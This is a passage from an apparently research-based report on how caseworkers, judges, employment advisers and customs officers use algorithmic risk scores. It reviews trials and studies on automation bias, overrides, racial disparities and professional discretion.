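Participants in these experiments made between one and ten decisions with the system, but a benefits officer might make thousands. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that limited experience is why they found no automation bias, unlike studies of pilots and doctors. People in aviation and healthcare use reliable automation every day and come to trust it, whereas most of the Dutch participants had little experience of public algorithms. Officials might defer more as they get used to a system that performs well. Selten and colleagues raise the same possibility about police officers. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

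This could happen in an office. Suppose an officer handles 40 cases a day with a program that is wrong in 2% of them, and needs ten minutes to check each recommendation properly. She would spend six hours and forty minutes a day looking for errors and find, on average, fewer than one a day. After a month, she might start to skim. In the school-board experiments, by contrast, every participant had only one decision to think about and faced a conflict between the score and the other evidence.

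Those participants also did not have to search for the contrary evidence, because it was next to the score. The experiment therefore tested whether people ignore evidence in front of them, but automation bias also includes failing to look for evidence. A caseworker may have to open an old file or telephone a school to discover that a score is wrong, and she can fail to do so without feeling that she is deferring to a machine. Kahn and colleagues' design likewise could not detect errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

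Researchers often remove inattentive people from their data. In the first two school-board studies, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc excluded anyone who failed an attention check or finished in under three minutes. This is good practice in a survey, but an office cannot exclude officials who rush through their files. Selten and colleagues used no attention checks for this reason, and kept every officer who completed at least one scenario.

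Fewer studies have examined how workload and surroundings affect trust than how characteristics of the person or the system do. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) combined 30 experiments and estimated the effects of personal and system characteristics, but found too few results to do the same for the work environment.

Regular use could also make officials averse to algorithmic advice. Dietvorst and colleagues' finding would suggest that an officer who sees a program make foolish mistakes every week may stop reading its output. Her reaction depends largely on which mistakes she sees. If the program flags an obviously honest claimant, she notices as soon as she opens the file, but she seldom hears about missed frauds or wrong refusals. She could therefore come to distrust the program where its errors are harmless but still trust it where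 they do damage.

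## Risk scores in child protection

Several American counties have given child-protection workers risk scores for years, and researchers have studied thousands of the resulting decisions to see how often workers agreed with the score. In one county, they also used hospital records to see what happened to the children.

### The decision and the score

Teachers, doctors, police officers and relatives report suspected abuse or neglect to a hotline. The agency cannot visit every family, so workers decide, often within minutes, which reports to investigate. A child may die if workers dismiss a report of real danger, but a needless investigation can frighten and stigmatise a family. An investigator who visits may close the case, arrange services or, in extreme cases, ask a court to remove the child.

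Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand built the Allegheny tool and similar ones in parts of Colorado. The tools' scores, from 1 to 20, reflect the chance that the agency will remove a child from home within two years, but the scale is easy to misread. In the county where Grimon and Mills ran their trial, a score of 15 meant only a 14% chance of removal, compared with 48% for a score of 20.

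The Colorado tools mostly summarise a family's past contact with the agency and leave out the new allegation. A child with no history might get a low score despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. Another child might get a high score because of a long history, even though the new report describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect. Workers therefore have to combine the score with information the tools lack.

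### A randomised trial in Colorado

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to review the reports. After someone read out the allegation, a team member, usually the supervisor, looked up the family in the tool. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the screen showed no score. Families who were reported again stayed in the same group, so the control group remained a fair measure of outcomes without the tool.

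Managers encouraged teams to consult the score but did not require it. Teams still wrote the score down in at least 73% of the decisions for which it was available. They then talked until they all agreed on what to do.

Because an agency's own decisions shape its records, Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after the first report. The *p*-value in the table is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the score had no effect.

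| Outcome per 100 children | Without score | Change with score | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions for injury | 16.6 | −3.4 (−21%) | 0.068 |
| High-priority admissions | 54.3 | −6.9 (−13%) | 0.112 |
| Visits involving drugs or alcohol | 7.9 | −3.4 (−44%) | 0.063 |
| Visits with a diagnosis of maltreatment | 1.2 | −0.2 (−16%) | 0.585 |
| Children in the worst 1% for overall harm | 1.5 | −0.9 (−60%) | 0.004 |

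The overall measure of harm combines the first four outcomes with avoidable emergency visits and intentional injuries. It fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046), about a ninth of the difference between children the agency removed from home and those it did not. Grimon and Mills preregistered the six components, but not the method of combining them or the comparison of the worst-affected 1%. Most other ways of combining the components gave similar results. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that access to the score helped children, but weaker evidence for any single figure, including the 21% fall in injuries.

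The benefit seems to have come from teams choosing better among children with similar scores. It did not come from investigating more high-scoring children or more children overall, since teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score. When teams had the score, the children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% in the control group, although the investigators did not see the scores.

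The findings on racial and other disparities are much less certain. Only 170 of the children were Black. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children in the lower half of the risk range than other children at similar risk, while with the score the rates were similar. But some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, and the estimated 13-point fall in investigations of all Black children is imprecise. Gaps in later harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also shrank by half or more, but none of these reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant joint result, but Grimon and Mills have since traced it to a problem with a software command and corrected it.

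### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

If high scores predict harm, perhaps the agency should simply investigate the children with the highest scores. No group in the trial had its cases decided this way, because the law requires some investigations of low-scoring children and rules out some of high-scoring ones. Grimon and Mills estimated the result from the control group in four steps:

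1. They ranked the children by score and supposed that the agency investigated the top 30%, the same share as in the trial.
2. Where the team had made the same decision as this rule, they used what actually happened to the child.
3. Where the team had investigated a child and the rule would not have, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit.
4. Where the rule would have investigated a child and the team had not, they tried a range of values for how much good a visit would have done.

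The third step favours the algorithm, since some of those visits presumably protected children. Even so, teams with the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone for any realistic value of a visit, though the difference was not statistically significant. The algorithm alone would also have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without it.

Grimon and Mills conclude that workers and the algorithm together outperform either alone. The trial directly supports only the comparison with workers alone. The comparison with the algorithm alone depends on assumptions, and the algorithm had no information about the current allegation. An algorithm with that information might do better.

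### What caseworkers said about the scores

In Douglas County, Colorado, Eiermann and colleagues obtained usable recordings of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports. The county had just introduced its tool, and only some of the teams could see a score. Workers spent about 12 minutes per report on average. They reviewed the family's history and the new allegation, formed an initial view, and only then looked at the score, if their team could see one.

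When the score matched their view, workers acknowledged it and moved on. They were indifferent to middling scores. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called such scores "useless". The screen also showed the percentage of children removed at each score, but no team used this to agree on a percentage above which it would normally investigate.

When the score contradicted their view, workers usually explained it away. They thought the tool gave too much weight to old history and to particular facts such as drinking, and that it lacked context. One team decided not to investigate a report with a score of 19 because the agency had already looked into the family's earlier problems. These objections were often reasonable, since the tool left out the current report. But workers also expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, although the tool did not use those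 records, and some workers had not read the training materials.

Eiermann and colleagues found two cases in which a high score changed the outcome. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an ambiguous report of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, a worker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts, and the team reversed its decision. In the other, a team had set aside an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. A score of 20 made one worker uncomfortable enough to alert the colleagues handling that case.

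Two changed decisions among 207 reports would be about 1%, but the true rate is higher because many teams had no score to consult. Workers also knew that researchers were recording them. They did not resist the tool on principle, and some made a game of guessing the score before looking. Across the reports, the score had no statistically significant link to the decision to investigate.

The recordings came from a larger randomised trial by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, who also wrote the study of the meetings with a fourth researcher. According to Eiermann and colleagues, teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports, possibly because they worried more about missing a child in danger. Grimon and Mills write that discussions also became slightly shorter. The trial was too small to detect effects on the children, partly because of disruption from COVID-19.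 It also assigned the score by team and day, so a family reported twice might have a score the first time and none the second, which would tend to blur any lasting difference between the groups.

Teams in the two Colorado trials saw the score at different times, which may matter a good deal. In Grimon and Mills's county, they saw it before they deliberated, so it could affect what they discussed. In Douglas County, they saw it after forming a view, when it could only confirm or challenge that view. Nobody has tested whether this explains the different results, but a county could do so cheaply by varying when the score appears.

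### An effect that faded

In another large county in the western United States, teams could see scores in the morning but not in the afternoon because of a limitation in the case-management software. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this difference to estimate the tool's effect. Teams that could see the scores investigated fewer low-risk reports, and sent more of the low-risk reports they did pursue to a less intrusive form of assessment. They did not investigate more high-risk reports.

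These effects were modest and faded over time, even though teams consulted the score increasingly often. Workers may have learned what they could from the scores, or got used to looking at them without acting on them. The county's records also did not reliably show which reports had gone to morning teams before the county introduced the tool, so it is hard to be sure that morning and afternoon decisions would have followed the same trend without it.

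The screen coloured each score from green to red. Haim and Vaithianathan compared reports with almost the same predicted risk on either side of each colour boundary. Teams were more likely to investigate a report just inside the red "very high" category than one just outside it. This fits the attention to extreme scores in Douglas County, although at the other boundaries the study found no effect or, in one case, an effect in the opposite direction.

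They also calculated that ranking reports by score would have predicted removals better than the staff's own decisions did. This comparison somewhat favors the tool, which is designed only to predict removal, while staff have to decide whether a report justifies a visit. Vaithianathan also develops such tools, though the finding that this one had only a modest effect is not very favorable to it.

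### When the scores were wrong

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced its tool in August 2016. A single call worker there makes the initial decision. The first version of the tool estimated both the risk of removal and the risk of another report, and showed the worker the higher score. If the removal score was 18 or more, the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating.

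Workers followed this tool more closely than the Colorado teams followed theirs. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared 12,680 reports from before the tool's introduction with 10,946 from afterwards, excluding reports that the law required the county to investigate. The investigation rate rose from 65% to 77% for reports with removal scores of 18 or more, and fell from 61% to 49% for the rest. The share of investigations that led to services for the family rose from 14% to 17%, which suggests that workers got somewhat better at choosing which reports to investigate.

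The county later discovered that the tool had displayed some wrong scores. Database queries had returned zeros for families that had a history, so many of the wrong scores were too low. Most errors were small, and workers did not know about the fault. It created an experiment that researchers could not ethically have set up with real children.

Among reports that should have had the same score, workers investigated those shown with too low a score more often than those shown with the correct one. Had they simply followed the screen, they would have investigated a report that should have scored 16 but showed 11 less often than one that correctly showed 16. Workers had good reason to investigate the reports with low scores more often, because investigators later offered services to a larger share of these families. The fault did not affect reports at random, and the affected reports seem to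 have been riskier in ways that even the correct score did not capture. Workers could still hear the caller and look up the family's true history.

This is strong evidence that workers did not follow the scores blindly, but it cannot show exactly what they would have done with correct scores. The evidence about requiring a supervisor's approval is less reassuring. The fault wrongly triggered that requirement in 41 cases. Workers investigated these cases more often than similar reports, and the visits seemed less likely to lead to services. Fogliato and colleagues saw a possible sign of automation bias, though 41 cases are too few to establish it. Workers might also have investigated to avoid persuading a supervisor.

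*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compared 11 senior workers, who had done the job before the tool arrived, with 16 who started later and 49 temporary workers. The three groups handled reports with similar scores, but the senior workers investigated more often at almost every score. Newer workers' decisions followed the score more closely. Cheng and Chouldechova could not tell which group decided better because they had no good measure of which children needed a visit.

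They found no evidence that experience affected workers' ability to compensate for wrong scores. This is mildly encouraging given Bainbridge's worry about operators who have never run a plant by hand. But the newer workers still had senior colleagues around them and full access to the records, so the result provides little evidence about an office where everyone has learned the job with the tool. Child-protection agencies lose staff quickly, so some could soon be in that position.

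### Did the workers or the tool reduce racial gaps?

Black children make up a much larger share of the children reported in Allegheny County than of its population, and workers investigate reports about them more often. Some researchers credit the workers with keeping this gap from growing, while others credit the tool with narrowing it. They disagree partly because they make different comparisons.

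Fogliato and colleagues calculated the percentage of reports that workers investigated before and after the tool arrived. They then estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the same overall share of reports but chosen them strictly by score.

| Who decides | At least one Black child | No Black child | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 68 | 59 | 9 |
| Workers with the tool | 62 | 53 | 9 |
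| Tool alone (estimated) | 66 | 51 | 15 |

Workers therefore kept the racial gap smaller than it would have been under the tool alone, but the tool did not reduce the existing gap. Workers responded to the score in much the same way whatever the child's race, and the difference came from the other information they used. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues also argued in 2022, based on interviews with workers, that workers had reduced disparities in the algorithm's decisions.

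The case for the tool comes from Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2022), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services*. They too found no significant change in the gap between Black and white children across all reports. But among reports with scores of 19 or 20, the gap was 9.8 percentage points and shrank by 9.6 points. Most of these reports could go uninvestigated only with a supervisor's approval, so that rule may have narrowed the gap more than the score did.

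They also looked at what happened after an investigation. To separate the tool's effect from other changes, they compared its results with those for reports that the law always required the county to investigate. The racial gap in how often the county opened a case after investigating fell by 5.5 points, and the gap in removals within three months fell by 2.9 points. However, some of these gaps had begun to narrow sharply in the months before the county introduced the tool. The comparison helps with this problem only if nothing else was affecting the other reports at the time. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they also built the tool.

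The two accounts are compatible on the decision to investigate. Workers can reduce the disparity that an algorithm would produce alone, while a rule about the highest scores reduces the disparity that workers would produce alone. Neither account shows that the county made better decisions about Black children. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap among the highest scores seemed to close largely because workers investigated more white families. Workers may have been overlooking white children in danger, or more white families may now have gone through needless investigations, and it is impossible to tell which from the gap in investigation rates.

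### Better decisions without obedience

A risk score can protect children even when workers seldom do what it suggests. Suppose that 20 reports have high scores, five of them involve a child in serious danger, and a team has time to investigate six. Without the scores, the team visits two of the five endangered children. The scores prompt it to look more carefully at what has changed in each family, and it then visits four. The team investigates six of the 20 reports either way, so anyone who checked only that rate would miss that twice as many endangered children got a visit.

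Something like this seems to have happened in Grimon and Mills's trial. When teams did not have the score, children who would have scored 20 but were not investigated later suffered harm about 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams had it, the figure was about 0.1, though they investigated high-scoring children no more often. The difference just misses conventional statistical significance (*p* = 0.070).

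The teams' notes suggest how the score helped. When it was available, teams wrote more often about siblings and custody. For children with higher scores, they also wrote more about what was new or urgent. By quickly summarizing the family's history, the score probably freed teams to consider the current allegation in light of that history. The benefits came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those in which teams expressed uncertainty in their notes or talked for at least 15 minutes.

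Seeing a score, whatever its value, might also have reminded teams to consider a family's history. Grimon and Mills cannot rule this out. They can largely rule out that the act of checking the tool explains the effect, because teams in the control group also checked it and found no score.

The two changed decisions in the recorded Douglas County meetings do not rule out the benefit that Grimon and Mills estimate. They estimate that the score kept about 20 children out of the worst 1% for harm, which is fewer than one in a hundred of the children whose teams could see it. Teams presumably had to change more than 20 decisions, since not every visit prevents harm, but a benefit of this size could still come from a small number of changed decisions.

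The tool could also be worth its cost of about $280,000 over two years. Grimon and Mills put the public cost of maltreatment at at least $62,500 per child, which would make the saving for 20 children $1.25 million. Many of these children had probably been maltreated already, so the real saving may be much smaller, but a quarter of that amount would still cover the tool's cost.

A county that judges its tool by how often workers agree with it could therefore abandon a tool that is helping, or force workers to follow it more closely. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies might investigate every high-risk report unless the team gives reasons not to. This could help where workers ignore useful scores. In the county Grimon and Mills studied, this rule would mostly have sent investigators to high-scoring children whom teams chose not to investigate when they had the score. Those children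 came to little more harm than average without a visit.

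## Risk scores in courts, employment offices and inspectorates

The child-protection teams in Colorado had colleagues to argue with and managers who let them decide how much weight to give the score. Judges, employment advisers and inspectors work under different conditions. A bail judge may spend less than five minutes on a hearing but can disagree with a risk score without asking anyone. An employment adviser might have to explain such a disagreement to a supervisor, and a customs officer may have no say in which container to open.

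### Bail judges who overrule the algorithm

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what conditions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, who handled 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with a recommendation to release or detain and two scores from 1 to 6, for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest. The report also contained facts that the algorithm did not use, such as a full description of the charges and any concerns a pretrial officer added. Judges generally decided based on this report before the hearing, where the defendant appeared by video from jail.

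The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. Since it recommended detention in only about 16% of cases, the two kinds of override were about equally common. The recommendations still had some influence, because the share of defendants released fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the algorithm switched from recommending release to recommending detention.

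It is hard to tell whether the overrides improved decisions, because a strict judge will see fewer missed court dates by keeping more people in jail. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 miss court or are arrested again. If only 14 of the 80 defendants with the lowest scores would have done so, the judge's failure rate is 2.5 percentage points higher than the algorithm's. A judge who follows the algorithm's ranking but releases more people than it recommends would show no difference.

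The comparison also requires knowing what jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers could estimate this because the court's rota assigned cases to judges almost at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. For defendants below a given score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who got into trouble. They then extended the line to a release rate of 100%, which gave an estimate for the whole group.

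On average, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The article Angelova and colleagues published in 2025 still reports the 90–10 split.

Skilled and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who were similar on the facts it used. They differed in how they used other information. The less skilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the aggravating factors noted in the report. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. In a survey, they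 placed more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the skilled judges placed more on mental health, substance abuse and money.

A court would struggle to limit overrides to the skilled judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably and the two groups were similar in experience, politics and demographics. The one notable difference was that skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court could more easily train all its judges to ignore out-of-state addresses.

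These results would mean less if the judges had aims that the comparison leaves out. The law in this city allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct, so this is less of a problem than it would be in sentencing. Arrests also partly reflect where the police patrol, but the researchers found similar results when they counted only missed court dates.

### Do judges decide better with a score?

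An algorithm that outperforms most judges who see its advice has not necessarily improved their decisions. Testing that requires a comparison with judges who decide without it. Imai and colleagues ran the first randomised field trial of this kind, covering 1,891 cases and using the Public Safety Assessment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the assessment followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but made wrong decisions about reoffending no more or less often than judges who did not see it. The result was the same across race and gender. The 70% figure does not measure the assessment's influence, because judges would presumably have agreed with many of the recommendations anyway.

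A later analysis of the trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the assessment alone would have made more errors than the judges alone, mostly by recommending cash bail unnecessarily. This is the opposite of the finding in the mid-Atlantic city, and neither result shows that judges or algorithms are better in general. The tools may explain part of the difference, because that city had developed its own algorithm, tested it on local defendants and updated it several times.

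The best evidence that judges add noise comes from Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also review. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. They tended to be too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too strict with low-risk people facing serious ones. A model trained only to copy the judges' decisions did better than the judges, probably because it reproduced their general habits without the variation from one day or defendant to the next. Angelova and colleagues trained a similar model for each of their two groups of judges, and only the skilled group did better than its model. This suggests that the skilled judges' departures from habit contained useful information.

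### What a recommendation adds

Before June 2011, Kentucky judges could already see a risk level for each defendant. A new policy then instructed them to consider it and recommended no money bail (the sum a defendant must post to leave jail) for those at low or moderate risk. The state still calculated risk the same way, so *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) could use the new policy to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction.

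With the recommendation, decisions without money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, even though judges already had the risk level and so gained no new information about risk. Some judges had probably ignored the risk level until the policy made them consider it. Albright estimated that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases, and adjusted for the rest. The recommendation alone still raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% for defendants just below the high-risk threshold. It also raised them by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, and whose low risk was already obvious to any judge.

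Albright suggests this is because a judge who follows official advice is less exposed to blame if the defendant commits a crime. The study does not observe judges' motives, so it cannot rule out that they also felt bound to respect what the legislature wanted. Either way, an office that adds a recommendation such as "release" or "suspend payment" to a score should expect officials to act differently, even if the score is the same.

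The 50% rise in lenient bail amounted to between 10 and 15 percentage points, according to an earlier version of Albright (2024). The American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%, whereas full compliance would have raised it by 37 points. Release presumably rose less than lenient bail because some defendants had already been paying money bail and going home.

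The earlier version also found that the recommendation widened the gap between Black and white defendants with the same score. Black defendants gained less from it, mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants responded to it less. A legislature that gives every court the same advice can therefore increase inequality if some courts follow it more than others, even if no judge treats any two defendants differently.

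In 2003, Virginia introduced a sentencing tool that recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges often departed from its recommendations, and that an offender's age, marital status, employment and race helped predict when they did. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences, while Black offenders received longer ones. A simulation suggested that if judges had followed every recommendation, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, with slightly more reoffending. The simulation assumed that people sent to prison would otherwise have reoffended as often as free people with the same score. That may be too optimistic if judges had noticed real dangers that the tool missed.

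The tool's influence in Virginia weakened over time, as happened in one of the child-protection studies, so there was no sign of growing automation bias.

Judges can also follow an algorithm's recommendations for reasons unrelated to the case. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing a contested election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed.

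### Ignored in Pennsylvania, expected in Eau Claire

For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other criminal justice officials in Pennsylvania and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored a recently introduced risk tool for sentencing. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* describes earlier interview studies, which also found that court officials held mixed opinions of risk scores and that some used them in hearings much more than others.

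Eau Claire County in Wisconsin had a very different experience. Hartmann and Wenzelburger (2021), in *Uncertainty, risk and the use of algorithms in policy decisions*, interviewed six people there about COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The county uses it together with a much simpler one:

- Proxy has three questions, on a person's age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests. Officials use it at the time of arrest, and it needs no consent.
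- COMPAS has 137 questions and also assesses which problems, such as criminal friends, might lead the person to reoffend. Officials use it for people whom Proxy rates as medium or high risk, if they agree after talking to a lawyer.

Both tools sort people into low, medium and high risk, and all the interviewees used these categories to explain how they assess risk. One said that when lawyers present an agreed sentence, the judge now begins by asking, "Was a COMPAS done?", and that the lawyers need a reason if it wasn't.

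Judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and police in the county had met for years in a joint council, and a federal agency gave them training and technical help when they introduced COMPAS. They helped decide how to use the scores, which may be why they came to expect them. But most of the people interviewed had taken part in that work, so they were unlikely to be its harshest critics. Six interviews also cannot show how often a score changed a sentence.

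COMPAS influenced cases before they reached a judge. A defence lawyer could use a low score to persuade the prosecutor to defer a first drug-dealing charge, and the two sides could agree more quickly that someone did not need probation. A low result on Proxy could lead to a person never being charged. Counting only how often judges departed from COMPAS would miss these effects.

One interviewee praised the tools for bringing "a level of certainty" to the analysis of an individual. The scores are only probabilities, and a judge who forgets this has less reason to look for contrary evidence. No interviewee mentioned being able to blame the software as an advantage, although the researchers did not ask about this directly.

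### Sorting jobseekers

Employment offices use scores to decide how much and what kind of help to give jobseekers. Hartmann and Wenzelburger expected staff there to behave much like the officials in Eau Claire, because the results of retraining are as uncertain as those of imprisonment, even though retraining is less drastic. Evidence from two countries suggests that whether advisers behave this way depends on what happens if they do nothing.

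In 2014, Poland began dividing unemployed people into three profiles, based on their answers in a computer-assisted interview. The profile determined which forms of help a person could get. Staff could override it, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, because they had little time to reconsider a result, feared trouble with their supervisors, or thought the computer more objective than they were. The figure may understate their influence, since an adviser who helps to record the answers can affect the profile without overriding it.

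*Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) describes an experiment in which Swiss caseworkers largely ignored a program's suggestions. The program predicted how each jobseeker would fare in each available scheme and suggested the best one. A randomly chosen half of the caseworkers in the pilot offices received the suggestions, and they kept full discretion over which scheme to choose.

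In Poland, a profile took effect unless a member of staff changed it, while in Switzerland a suggestion had no effect unless a caseworker adopted it. Staff in both countries mostly did what required no extra effort, which led to nearly total compliance in Poland and very little in Switzerland. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the systems and labour markets also differed, but it fits the results better than a national difference in willingness to follow computers.

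### Choosing whom to inspect

Tax and customs authorities have used computers to target their checks for decades. The International Monetary Fund guide *Understanding Artificial Intelligence in Tax and Customs Administration* (Aslett, González and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to expert systems, which applied rules supplied by experienced staff and spread between the 1970s and the 1990s. Since the 2010s, authorities have invested heavily in machine learning for the same purpose. *Ethics in AI Use for Tax Administration* (Nezhad Nisi, Daly and Dechesne, 2025) reports that managing risk is now the most common use of AI in tax administration and attributes its rapid spread partly to staff cuts.

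Public bodies probably accept the use of risk scores to select inspections so easily because they have to select anyway. A port that receives thousands of containers a day will leave most of them closed with or without an algorithm, and nobody has a right to go uninspected. An official can also correct a bad selection before anyone pays a fine, as with checks on benefit advances. European Union law requires customs authorities to base their checks primarily on risk analysis, using electronic techniques.

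Inspectors may still resist a ranking. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a pilot in which a city inspections department tried a simple algorithm and a more sophisticated one. Both greatly improved predictions of where inspectors would find violations. But inspectors kept the authority to decide where to go, and they overrode the rankings, partly to serve other aims of the department. Their choices did not improve results, so the department gained little from the predictions. The researchers also interviewed 55 departments, all of which left inspectors considerable authority.

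Belgian customs has taken away most of its officers' authority to decide what to inspect. For *Customs at a Distance and Abstract Police*, Lenjou (2025) spent three months visiting its offices, met more than 70 officers, and interviewed 39 people in and around the field. Officers used to choose the goods, plan the check and carry it out. Now a central department in Brussels writes risk profiles, a regional team refines the resulting selections, and a control room schedules them. The officer who carries out the check "performs what the computer says", as one put it, and may not open a suspicious consignment that is not on the schedule.

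Some officers felt their experience had become useless, but several also saw an advantage. Drug gangs have less reason to bribe an officer who cannot choose which container to inspect, because they would have to corrupt the whole chain. This benefit does not depend on better prediction, so a department could also get it by selecting containers at random.

The arrangement also makes the system harder to improve. Officers often do not know why the system selected a consignment, and their time for each check includes driving there and finding the goods. Central staff complained that officers' reports lacked the detail needed to refine the profiles. Even excellent reports would cover only the goods that officers had opened, so the department would also need a random control group like the one in DWP's advances scheme.

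### The cost of being selected

Being selected for a check can burden honest traders and taxpayers as well as benefit claimants. A trader may lose a sale while a container waits, and a small business may pay an accountant to answer a tax inspector's questions. Nezhad Nisi and colleagues compare this with cancer screening, where doctors accept many false alarms because a further test will clear the healthy patients and a missed cancer can kill. They warn that false alarms are more serious when the state uses its coercive powers. Selection may lead only to a request for one more receipt, which is much like a second scan, or to a bank account being frozen during an investigation, which is already a punishment in practice.

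Risk scores also concentrate inspections on the same businesses. Suppose a tax authority checks 5% of businesses each year. If it chose at random, an honest business would have about a 0.1% chance of being checked three or more times in five years. If it always checks the 5% with the highest scores, an honest restaurant whose cash sales put it in that group could be checked every year. A more accurate score would put fewer honest businesses in that group, but those still in it would be checked just as often. The authority could help them by lowering a business's score after a clean inspection or by limiting how often it checks any one business, though a fraudster who passed one check might take advantage of either rule.

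### Why some officials override and others do not

| Officials | What they received | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city | Scores and a recommendation | Overrode 18% of recommendations |
| Judges in the randomised trial | Scores and a recommendation | Departed from about 30% |
| Polish employment staff | A profile that applied unless they changed it | Changed fewer than 1% |
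| Swiss caseworkers | A suggested scheme | Largely ignored it |
| Belgian customs officers | A scheduled inspection | Had no power to choose another |

The percentages measure different things, since a judge choosing between release and detention will agree fairly often with almost any source of advice. Still, lack of time cannot by itself explain why officials follow advice, because the bail judges had only minutes and often overrode it. Overriding took them no extra time, whereas a Polish adviser who changed a profile took on more work and perhaps an awkward conversation. High status may help a judge disagree, but the Swiss caseworkers, who lacked that status, also ignored their program.

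Officials who override a decision also need something better to offer. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, treat overrides as limited, since a caseworker can move only so many homeless households from a shelter into transitional housing. Suppose she has two decisions left and can make one exception. In half of all cases the standard rule is already right, and in the rest an exception does 10 units of good on average. Saving the exception for the second decision is therefore worth 5 units on average, so she should use it on the first only if it would do more than 5 units of good. If a few cases involve very large gains, such as getting a family away from immediate danger, she should hold out for a larger gain before using it.

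Researchers using records from St. Louis worked out a standard rule from caseworkers' past housing assignments and counted departures from it as exceptions. No algorithm was advising the caseworkers. Their exceptions shifted towards whichever kind of accommodation people had recently left. They also made more exceptions on Mondays and early in the financial year, though staffing and intake schedules could explain that. Similar patterns could appear when staff override a real recommendation. If overrides fell in an office like this one because the housing was full, managers might wrongly conclude that staff had come to trust the system.

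## Professional discretion and where it moves

The St. Louis caseworkers had no algorithm to override, but they made exceptions, as front-line officials have long done. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) is the classic account of why they can. It argues that the decisions and routines of police officers, teachers, welfare workers and lower-court judges "effectively become the public policies they carry out". A legislature may promise help to everyone in need, but what a claimant gets depends partly on the official handling the case.

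### Why officials have room to choose

Lipsky gave three reasons why managers cannot simply remove frontline officials' discretion. Some situations are too complicated for written instructions, since no manual could tell a police officer how to handle every hostile encounter. The public also wants officials to be impartial but still respond with compassion to people's circumstances. Finally, discretion supports officials' self-respect and encourages clients to believe that the official can help them. A better computer system might handle more complicated situations, but it would do less for a claimant who wants a person to listen to her or an official who wants her judgment to count.

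Lipsky used the word "discretion" more broadly than lawyers do. American welfare rules were so long, and changed so often, that staff could enforce only some of them. An officer who skips a required check because thirty people are waiting is exercising discretion in Lipsky's sense, even though she has no legal right to choose.

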